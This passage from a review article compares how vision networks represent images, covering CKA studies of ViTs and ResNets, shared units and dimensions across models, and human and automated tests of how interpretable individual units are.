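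With both high-norm patches and the block structure, a small share of inputs, often with plain backgrounds, produces very large activations, and a modest change in training removes the effect without reducing accuracy. Whether the two have a common cause is unknown.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Soon after vision transformers appeared, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared them with ResNets. Most of the networks were trained on the same labelled images, Google's JFT-300M collection, so neither the data nor the training objective can explain the main differences.

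CKA showed distinct stages in the ResNets, with early layers quite unlike late ones, while the ViTs' layers were much more similar to one another. Roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's layers resembled the lower half of a ResNet's, so the ViT needed fewer layers to reach similar representations. The last third of the ViT's layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

One reason is that self-attention can combine distant parts of an image even in the lowest layers. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate weighted averages. Raghu and colleagues measured the distance to the most heavily weighted patches, averaged over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads concentrated on nearby patches and others on distant ones. In the highest layers, all heads drew on the whole image. The early heads that used nearby patches produced representations most like those of a ResNet's early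 layers, and the resemblance fell steadily as the distance grew.

The uniformity comes largely from skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, letting information pass through unchanged. ResNets also have skip connections, but these contribute more to the activations in ViTs. When the researchers trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block of layers, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing them from a block in the middle of the network reduced accuracy by 4%.

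One difference between ViTs and ResNets came from how they classify rather than from their architecture. In the last layer of a ViT, each patch token still resembled its own part of the photograph, while a ResNet's activations were less tied to a location. A ResNet classifies from the average over all positions, but a standard ViT uses a separate class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from an average instead, its tokens also became less tied to their locations. Darcet and colleagues later found that the high-norm patches also lose much of their information about position.

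The amount of training data also affected what ViTs learned. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to focus on nearby patches in their early layers, and they were much less accurate. Convolutional networks have this local focus built in. Even with 10% of JFT-300M, a ViT's early layers closely resembled those of a ViT trained on the full dataset, but its later layers needed far more data to do so, especially in the larger model. The differences found between a large and a small ViT can therefore depend on the size of the training set.

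### Do networks that end alike take the same steps?

Two networks could reach similar final representations through different processing steps. For example, one might separate objects by shape and then by colour, while another might do the reverse. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) looked for such differences in four large models: a supervised ViT, a supervised convolutional network (ConvNeXt), DINOv2, and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel.

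They used a measure called information imbalance:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A

N is the number of images. If the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B, the value is close to 0. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the value is about 1. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2.

Unlike CKA, this measure depends on direction. Suppose layer A records both a dog's breed and the colour of the background, while layer B records only the breed. A beagle's nearest neighbour in A is another beagle on a similar lawn, which is also close in B. Its nearest neighbour in B might be a beagle on a red sofa, which is far from it in A. Δ(A → B) is therefore lower than Δ(B → A), which indicates that A contains more information than B.

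Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best, even across different models. Early layers grouped images by simple visual properties, and later ones increasingly by meaning. This confirms earlier findings from supervised convolutional networks and extends them to transformers and self-supervised training. In iGPT, however, all layers were similar to each other and to the early layers of the other models. Its grouping by meaning was weak, peaked in the middle layers and then declined, which makes sense for a network whose final task is to predict a pixel.

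Mahaut and Baroni also found wide zones of similar layers in the middle of these models. Layers were also similar across most pairs of models, whereas the blocks in the CIFAR networks were unique to each network. This shows that similarities between neighbouring layers aren't always specific to one network, but it doesn't refute the older finding, because the two results come from different measures.

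Supervised and self-supervised training differed most clearly in the later layers. The researchers sorted images into high, middle and low groups for number of edges, warmth of colour and roughness of texture, then measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbours were in at least one of the same groups. In the early layers of all four models, the share was over 48%, compared with 15.2% for random neighbours. It fell considerably in the later layers of the two supervised classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. DINOv2 therefore kept simple visual information while also grouping images by meaning.

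Mahaut and Baroni suggest that a classifier no longer needs colour and edge information once it has identified the object, whereas DINOv2's objective rewards detail beyond the class. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training objective from that of size. The two models that kept the information have more than a billion parameters each, while the classifiers have 304 million and 350 million. DINOv2 also has the widest layers, so it may keep the information just because it has more room.

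Differences between architectures also persisted. Representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt. In an extreme case, a linear probe for one ImageNet class reached 100% accuracy in an early ConvNeXt layer, dropped to 50% for a few layers and then rose again. Some of this variation could be noise, because the researchers tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 photographs per class. Still, information imbalance showed the same irregularity with much larger samples.

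Training seems to reduce the difference in smoothness that architecture creates between ConvNeXts and transformers. A ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3's objective changed more smoothly than the supervised versions, though less smoothly than the transformers. So did ConvNeXt V2, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images and also has a modified architecture. Mahaut and Baroni could not tell whether the training objective or the amount of data was responsible.

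### A unit for the spider, the drawing and the word

Training on captions can give a network features that connect very different images. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined a CLIP model whose image network was an enlarged ResNet-50. For each unit, they collected the photographs that activated it most and used an algorithm to generate images that activated it even more. One unit in the penultimate layer responded to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume.

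In 2005, neuroscientists reported similar cells in people, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Earlier image classifiers were less flexible. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contrasts the CLIP unit with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

The captions are a likely cause, since a photograph of a spider, a cartoon of one and a sign reading "spider" can all have captions containing the same word. But CLIP and InceptionV1 also differ in size and in the variety of their training images. ImageNet contains few drawings, so a classifier trained on it gains little from connecting them with photographs. Transformers are not necessary, because this CLIP model processes images with a ResNet.

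The same connection between images and words can cause mistakes. A companion article, OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding such text to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, which shows that the link to written words affects the model's answers and not just one unit. SigLIP's strong results on objects identifiable only by their text suggest that more recent image-text models also use written words. Some of CLIP's units also reflected prejudices in the training data, such as a unit for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism.

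Single units give an incomplete picture of what CLIP represents. OpenAI's researchers report that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no unit for the city and no obvious combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated form.

### Similarity on one dataset may not hold on another

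If training determines which details a network keeps, two networks may represent one kind of image similarly and another kind differently. Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to textures and medical images. On each dataset, they used CKA to measure how similar each pair of models was. They correlated these scores between every two datasets to see whether model pairs that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on the other.

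Suppose three models A, B and C have CKA scores on ImageNet of 0.8 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. If the same pairs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on medical images, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because every pair has dropped by the same amount. If they instead score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the correlation is about 0, because A now resembles C more than it resembles B.

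Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the similarities therefore carries over fairly well from one dataset to another, but not reliably enough to judge from a single dataset. Aircraft and medical images agreed least with the others. Self-supervised models were more consistent, even when compared with models trained in other ways. Comparisons between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie representations to particular categories, which may be of little use for images outside those categories.

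Image-text models were the most similar to each other on individual datasets. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarity to each other was more consistent across datasets. This consistency might also have a technical cause, because researchers usually take representations from a layer further from the training task in self-supervised models than in other models.

Whether models with similar representations also have similar accuracy depends on the dataset. On single-domain collections, such as photographs of flowers, pairs of models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy, and no two highly accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet, the relationship was weak, and many accurate models had low CKA scores with each other. Ciernik and colleagues propose that varied photographs contain more context, so models can succeed using different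 cues, while telling closely related flowers apart requires more specific features. This limits the claim that all strong models are alike, which was originally tested on vision models using only photographs of scenes.

### What follows from size alone

Few comparisons hold the objective and data fixed, and even those within one family of networks may not. Mahaut and Baroni compared DINOv3 models ranging from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters and found the same overall pattern, in which layers at similar depths match best. But Meta distilled the smaller models from the largest one, which may explain the resemblance.

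Supervised models, which were not distilled in this way, gave mixed results. ViTs with 6 million to 304 million parameters followed broadly the same pattern, although the middle and late layers of the ViT-B were harder to predict from the other sizes. ConvNeXt varied more with size. In its three smaller versions, the early and late layers resembled only their immediate neighbours, while the largest version changed more gradually from layer to layer.

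Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 models and found that representations clustered mainly by training objective, with no obvious clusters by size or architecture. Similarities were somewhat more consistent between models of similar size than between models of different sizes. However, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

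The CIFAR experiments are the best controlled, and they show that the effect of size depends on how a network grows. On CIFAR-100, widening a 14-layer ResNet tenfold raised its accuracy from 67.8% to 80.2%. Deepening a narrow ResNet from 32 to 110 layers raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.0%, and going to 164 layers left it at 73.9%. Widening and deepening both eventually produced blocks of similar layers, so these blocks cannot be used to tell whether the extra capacity was useful.

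With the training recipe held fixed, size can therefore produce redundant layers and, in DINOv2, high-norm patches. A penalty can remove the redundant layers and a few registers can remove the high-norm patches, so neither is an unavoidable result of size. There is no comparable evidence that size alone produces units like CLIP's spider unit. Goh and colleagues concentrated on one CLIP model, so their study does not show whether a much smaller network trained on the same captions would connect the animal, the drawing and the word.

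## Which features recur from one network to another

Two networks can represent images similarly overall without any of their units matching, so researchers have to compare smaller parts of the networks to find out which features recur. They have tried matching single units, directions extracted by sparse autoencoders, and groups of images that a network represents similarly. The choice of what to match affects which features appear to recur, because two networks may contain the same feature but spread it over different units.

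### One architecture, four training runs

The simplest way to test whether features recur is to train networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four such networks, based on AlexNet, on the same ImageNet photographs, and all four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then ran the validation photographs through two of the networks and correlated each unit's activations in one with those of every unit in the same layer of the other. A correlation of 1 means that two units' activations rise and fall together exactly, even if one unit's activations are larger. The table shows how many units in the first network had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the second.

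| Convolutional layer | Units | Units without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the fourth layer, only about 30 of 384 units had a counterpart in another network. The networks had the same architecture, data, objective and accuracy, so a difference in capability cannot explain why the remaining units differed.

Networks may still share features that a one-to-one comparison of units misses. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units for human faces and another that uses five. One-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with an unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces. They therefore predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty for using many units. Reasonable predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and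 2.5 in the second, so the early layers share small groups of units. From the third layer upwards, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not fully explain why.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of units more systematically. They counted two groups as matching if weighted sums of the units in each could reproduce the units in the other. Corresponding convolutional layers in networks with different starting weights were less similar than researchers had generally expected. Model stitching can still succeed despite these differences because a stitched network needs only the information that affects its final answer.

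The Circuits team's recurring features, such as detectors for curves and for fine detail next to a smooth area, also come from early layers. The team found them in four architectures, all convolutional, so these examples provide little evidence about features for whole objects or about transformers.

### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to networks with different architectures and tasks. It compares a generative network, which produces images, with several networks that analyse images. In one case, the generative network produced 1,600 images. The researchers passed these through the other networks and compared where in each image the units were active. A unit in the generative network and a unit in another network match if each is among the other's five most similar units. A Rosetta neuron is a unit in the generative network that has such a match in every other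 network.

Matching two units only if each correlates most strongly with the other removes many false matches. Suppose a wheel detector in network A correlates 0.8 with a wheel detector in network B and 0.6 with B's bus detector. A has no bus detector, so B's bus detector also correlates most strongly with A's wheel detector. But A's wheel detector correlates more strongly with B's wheel detector, so the two wheel detectors match and the bus detector remains unmatched. The rule sets no minimum correlation, however, so two units can match simply because neither correlates more strongly with any other unit.

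### More shared units, but a smaller share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used this method to test whether larger models share more units. Their vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and came from three families: OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The researchers paired each model with a generative model of similar size, showed it 50,000 generated pictures, and allowed each unit only one partner. They found that the number of matched units R grows with the total number of units N roughly as

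R = c · N^α

where c is a constant and α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest vision models had about 15 times as many units as the smallest. With α = 0.6, that gives about five times as many matched units, but their share of all units falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches and no consistent trend, so the matching method alone does not produce the growth.

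Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a result of limited space. They assume superposition and give the feature with rank r an importance of r^(−β), with β greater than 1. For each feature, the network can set an isolation level s_r, which is roughly the ratio of the feature's signal to the interference from other features in the unit that carries it best. Training then acts as if it maximised

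Σ_r r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than cleaning up a clear one. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

If β is 2, for example, quadrupling the number of units doubles the cutoff rank, say from 200 to 400. The isolation of the 100th feature then rises from 2² − 1 = 3 to 4² − 1 = 15, and features between ranks 200 and 400 become partly isolated. But four times as many units isolate only twice as many features. If separate networks rank features similarly, their isolated features will match, while their other units will contain mixtures that differ from network to network.

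The theory predicts that matched units become clearer as models grow and that unmatched units do not. Dravid and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP by showing the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asking whether they shared one coherent visual feature. As the models grew, the share of matched units that passed this test rose, and the share of unmatched units that passed fell. The test used no human judges, and the theory assumes its space budget instead of deriving it from how networks learn. If the theory is right, a larger model can contain more clear, shared units than a smaller one even though a randomly chosen unit is less likely to be clear. Studies that sample units at random could then find falling interpretability and miss the increase in recognisable features.

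### Comparing sparse autoencoders

SAEs can also find features that are spread over many units, but comparing two networks then requires matching two lists of thousands of features. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues avoided this step in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by training one SAE on a small set of vision models at once. The SAE represents each image with a single list of active features and rebuilds every network's activations from that list. A feature that helps rebuild all of them counts as shared. As in model stitching, one such feature could still stand for two properties that nearly always occur together.

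Another obstacle is that two SAEs trained on the same network can produce different features. Training starts from random directions, and more than one set of directions can rebuild the activations almost equally well. One run might represent dogs with a single direction, while another uses separate directions for their faces and bodies. A feature that seems to exist in only one network may therefore be an accident of one run, so researchers need to know how well two runs on the same network agree before they can judge how well different networks agree. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, a more stable variant for large vision models.

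### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made the largest comparison of this kind. They described each model by how similarly it represents pairs of photographs, so they did not have to match units or activation directions. Their 162 models included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, trained with labels, with images alone or with captions.

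1. Take each model's penultimate-layer activations for 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. These are 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories.
2. Convert the distance between each pair of photographs into a similarity S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²), where z_i is the list of activations for photograph i and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Find a table W with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its values show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.
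4. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, using each exactly once, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. Agreement is the square of the cosine between two columns.
5. Shuffle the photographs 1,000 times and correct each agreement value for chance, as in null calibration.
6. Average a dimension's corrected values over the other 161 models. The result is its universality score.

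Step 3 works because a few dimensions can account for many similarities. Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "red". A grey cat has the values (1, 0), a fire engine (0, 1) and a ladybird (0.7, 0.7). Multiplying matching values and adding the products gives a similarity of 0 between the cat and the fire engine, and 0.7 between the ladybird and either of them. Rotating all the values by 45 degrees would leave these similarities unchanged but make one of the values negative. Banning negative values therefore removes much of the freedom to rotate them, which is what makes single units hard to compare.

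Universality scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. To estimate the highest realistic score, Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition of each model from different random starts. Two runs on the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Retraining the models would probably lower the ceiling further, just as retraining AlexNet lowered the agreement between its single units. A score of 0.54 is also an average, so it could mean that about half the models have nearly the same dimension or that most of them have a roughly similar one.

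The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise, 0.031 for a decomposition based on the raw pixels and 0.047 for untrained networks. Trained models therefore share something that neither the pixels nor the architectures provide. But when the researchers compared untrained networks with each other, the average was 0.223, slightly higher than among trained models. Networks can agree simply because they process the same photographs in similar ways, so judging whether they have learned anything about the world requires looking at what the shared dimensions contain, not just how closely the networks agree.

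### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to label 1,059 dimensions that represented the full set. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest values, at most one per category, and decided whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% represented a concept, alone or together with an appearance. One widely shared dimension, for example, had high values for prepared food.

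The labels are only moderately reliable. When the researchers randomly split a dimension's raters into two halves, the halves typically chose the same majority label in 57% of the splits. However, a check without raters gave a similar result. The more universal a dimension was, the better the researchers could predict its values from the meanings of the category names, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two measures of meaning. Simple image statistics, such as colour and contrast, predicted universal dimensions no better than others.

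Universal dimensions also follow object categories more closely. Differences between categories accounted for about 78% of the variation in values in the most universal tenth of dimensions, but about 29% in the least universal tenth, where most of the variation was among photographs of the same category. A dimension in the least universal tenth might separate photographs of mugs by background or viewpoint instead of separating mugs from spoons.

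These results are among the best evidence that the features networks share are ones people can recognise, at least for the broad groupings that this method detects. But the unshared dimensions matter too. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities hardly more than removing a model-specific one. Each model therefore organises images partly by properties that few other models use and that people cannot name.

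One objection is that the analysis used the penultimate layer, just before the output, where grouping images by category is most useful for classification. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, with new raters.

| Depth in the network | Average universality | Correlation of universality with interpretability | Correlation of universality with conceptual content |
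|---|---|---|---|
| Early (10%) | 0.377 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Middle (50%) | 0.349 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Late (90%) | 0.243 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

At every depth, people found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret. The link between universality and concepts was much weaker in early layers, where raters called only 3% of dimensions purely conceptual. Agreement between models was lower in layers closer to the output, which broadly fits the results from AlexNet and the Circuits team's early-layer detectors. The averages come from separate comparisons at each depth, so small differences between them mean little.

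### Universality does not rise with accuracy or size

Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 universality scores and found no relationship between that average and accuracy. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.04 across the 101 models with a known accuracy, and the correlation with the number of parameters was 0.08 across all 162. If capability brought convergence, we would expect more accurate models to have more universal dimensions.

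This flat average is compatible with the growing number of Rosetta neurons in larger models, because the two studies count different things. Mahner and colleagues gave every model exactly 50 dimensions, so their average can show whether a typical dimension is more widely shared, but not whether a larger model has more shared features in total. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matched units rises with model size, while their share of all units falls.

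The result also does not directly refute the claim that strong models are alike, because universality measures how much a model resembles the whole collection, which consists largely of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If the strongest models had converged on features that weaker ones lack, they would resemble each other but could still score low. Comparing only the most accurate models with each other would test this. The collection leaves out DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP, so it cannot show whether the newest foundation models share more features.

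Improving a weak network may affect its similarity to other networks more than improving a strong one. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues in which networks trained from different random starting weights were more similar to each other if they worked well on new images than if they overfitted. Learning general patterns instead of memorising the training images may therefore make networks more alike, even if further gains in accuracy do not.

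### Architecture, objective and data

Mahner and colleagues also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | What the models had in common | Models | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ImageNet labels | 64 | No significant effect |
| Visual task | ResNet-50, same images | 23 | Large effect, with object and scene classification highest |
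| Self-supervised objective | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | Contrastive methods higher, but not significantly (p = 0.065) |
| Captions, images alone or both | ViT, same 15 million images | 9 | Captions alone lower, but not significantly (p = 0.43) |
| ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k | Matched architectures | 12 | No significant effect |
| Web-scale dataset | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7 | Less variation than among seven random models |
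| Type of training image | Same architecture and objective | 4 | 0.056 for faces alone, 0.102–0.106 for varied objects |

The 23 networks in the second row came from the Taskonomy benchmark. They share an architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth and removing noise. All of them scored low compared with the full collection, but classification produced more universal dimensions than geometric tasks or tasks on flat image patterns. The architecture and images were the same, so this difference must come from the task.

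Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. This is fair for the collection as a whole, but it does not show that the objective and data have little influence. Several groups were small, so the tests could easily have missed real effects. Among the self-supervised models, contrastive and other methods differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, a large gap even though it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The seven CLIP models had similar scores despite their different datasets, but they also had the same objective and architecture, so their scores should be similar if the objective determines which features are shared. Training only on faces does matter, but the choice among large web datasets seems to matter little.

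CLIP's objective produced slightly lower universality scores than training on the same images without captions. The scores should have been higher if captions give networks more human concepts in a way that makes the networks more alike. Nine models are too few to establish that captions lower universality, but there is no sign among them that captions raise it.

### Shared dimensions, monkeys and people

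Mahner and colleagues suggest that models share these dimensions because the dimensions reflect the visual world, which has also shaped animal vision. To test this, they used each model's 50 dimensions to predict recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had seen the THINGS photographs. Models with higher average universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. Untrained networks also agreed with each other, but their universality was almost unrelated to how well they predicted the recordings (0.06). The shared structure that helps predict IT recordings therefore seems to come from learning.

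In the behavioural test, people looked at sets of three photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The researchers then measured how often each model's dimensions led to the same choice. This accuracy correlated with universality at 0.76. Part of both correlations may come from narrowly trained networks, such as those for removing noise, which could be both unusual and poor at predicting people or monkeys.

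A comparison within each model avoids that problem. Mahner and colleagues divided each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half. The universal half matched human choices 42% of the time and the specific half 37%, where chance is 33%. The difference is statistically reliable but modest. All 50 dimensions together averaged about 44%, so adding the specific half to the universal half improved the match only slightly. The universal half also predicted the IT recordings better than the specific half did.

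An experiment tested the connection in the other direction by further training nine models to match human similarity judgements. Universality increased in eight of the nine, and predictions of both IT recordings and human choices improved. Making a model more human-like can therefore also make it more like other models. But these models learned from human judgements directly, so the experiment does not show that higher accuracy would have the same effect.

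Chen and Bonner reported a similar link with human brains in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). According to Mahner and colleagues, that study found that the structure different networks share matches human visual cortex better than the structure specific to one network, but it did not establish what the shared structure contains. The newer work adds the human labels and extends the result to macaque recordings and behaviour. Michael Bonner is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

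### How the method and the photographs affect the result

The decomposition favours broad categories because it has only 50 dimensions for photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, so each dimension has to cover a large group, such as food or animals. A detector for a particular curve, or a feature stored in superposition, could affect the similarities too little to get its own dimension. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover superposed features. The method may therefore miss both fine features that many networks share and the predictive patterns that people cannot see.

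This bias does not explain why people could interpret the shared dimensions so much more easily than the others, since both came from the same decomposition. Some of the least shared dimensions might be leftovers that the method could not reproduce even on the same model. But most dimensions were fairly stable across runs, and half had an agreement between 0.75 and 0.90, so instability is unlikely to explain most of the low scores. Using 10, 30 or 100 dimensions also made little difference to which models were most universal, as all three rankings had correlations of at least 0.93 with the original.

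The choice of photographs is harder to correct for. THINGS contains objects that people have names for, mostly shown in the centre of the picture, so category is an obvious way to organise the images. The ranking of the models remained similar, with a correlation of 0.81, when the researchers used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in cluttered rooms and at unusual angles. But these are also objects that people use and name. The models are a selective sample too, because researchers mostly build networks for tasks that people find useful. Satellite pictures or microscope images would be a stricter test of whether networks still agree when everyday categories offer little help.

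## Whether people understand the features of stronger models better

In direct tests, people generally find the features of more accurate networks no easier to understand than those of less accurate ones, and sometimes harder. This is evidence against the view that more capable networks learn features people would recognise. But the size of the effect, and even the ranking of the networks, depends on how a test defines understanding. Several tests have also favoured some networks for reasons unrelated to how clear their features are.

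### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared networks without asking people about each unit. They assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts 1,197 concepts.

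*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the procedure for one unit:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Mark the positions where the activation is among the unit's highest 0.5%, and enlarge the marked area to the size of the image.
3. Compare this area with the area labelled for each concept. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that lies in both divided by the area that lies in at least one.
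4. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for the concept.

Suppose the marked area covers 500 pixels, the cats cover 2,000, and 100 pixels lie in both. The IoU is 100 / (500 + 2,000 − 100) = 0.042, so the unit counts as a cat detector even though four-fifths of its marked area lies outside the cats. The threshold has to be low because the marked area is small. If cats cover 5% of all positions and a unit's top 0.5% lies entirely on cats, its IoU is still only 0.1.

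Bau and colleagues ranked four convolutional networks by how many of their units matched a concept. This method can miss features that people understand but that have no label in the Broden dataset, such as InceptionV1's detectors for fine detail beside a smooth area. It can also count units that people would find confusing, because a unit that matches "cat" may also respond to other things. Colin and colleagues therefore object that the method equates matching a labelled concept with being understandable.

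### Choosing between two images

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues introduced a test of whether people can predict what a unit responds to. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

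*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this task to compare nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Six were ordinary ImageNet classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B. The others were an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and two CLIP models, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. The researchers had reason to expect clearer units in larger networks, because more units leave less need for superposition and because earlier work had found that networks trained on more data made decisions more like people's.

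They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of these passed their quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants did no better on any network than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the ViT. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to how often participants chose correctly.

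The experiment could have missed small differences because the researchers chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, the size they considered practically relevant. The full DINOv3 also has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest network in the experiment.

The researchers also tested participants with synthetic examples, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These were less helpful than photographs for every network tested this way, and participants' scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's synthetic examples significantly more helpful, but photographs still worked much better.

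A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images in the original task were among those that activated the unit most and least. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme images for ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. Participants' performance fell steeply when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, even though it still activated the unit more than nearly all other photographs did. With synthetic examples, performance was close to chance. Units that people understood well in the easier test weren't necessarily clear to them in the harder one.

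In the units that the researchers checked, the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes the drop more surprising, because a separate peak could have meant that a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else just below them. Participants had probably recognised what the most extreme examples had in common without learning what the unit responds to in general.

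### Replacing the participants with a formula

Human experiments are too expensive for comparing hundreds of networks. The nine-network study cost about $12,000, and its designers estimated that testing every unit of 835 models would cost more than $1 billion. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore automated the two-choice task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They used DreamSim, which combines several vision networks to measure how similar two images look and was adjusted to match human judgements.

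Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating examples and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones, while q⁺ and q⁻ are the two new images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between image q and the examples in E, the preference of q for the strong examples is

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

and the estimated probability of the right choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and α controls how quickly the probability changes. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

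Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.30, Δ(q⁻) is −0.10, and the difference is 0.40. With α = 6.25, p = σ(6.25 × 0.40) = σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, and the published scores reach 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25.

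The average MIS values for the networks in the 2023 experiment had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers considered the maximum possible given the noise in the human scores. For both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they also used the MIS to pick the 42 clearest and 42 least clear units not yet tested, then ran the human experiment on them. Participants found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder, as expected from the MIS.

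Average scores across the 835 models, which have more than 70 million units in total, ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.50 in the paper's text and −0.54 in its graph, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Evaluating nearly all units also removed an inconsistency in the earlier study, which took GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its processing blocks but included normalisation layers in other networks. Normalisation layers tend to be less clear than convolutional ones, according to the automated scores.

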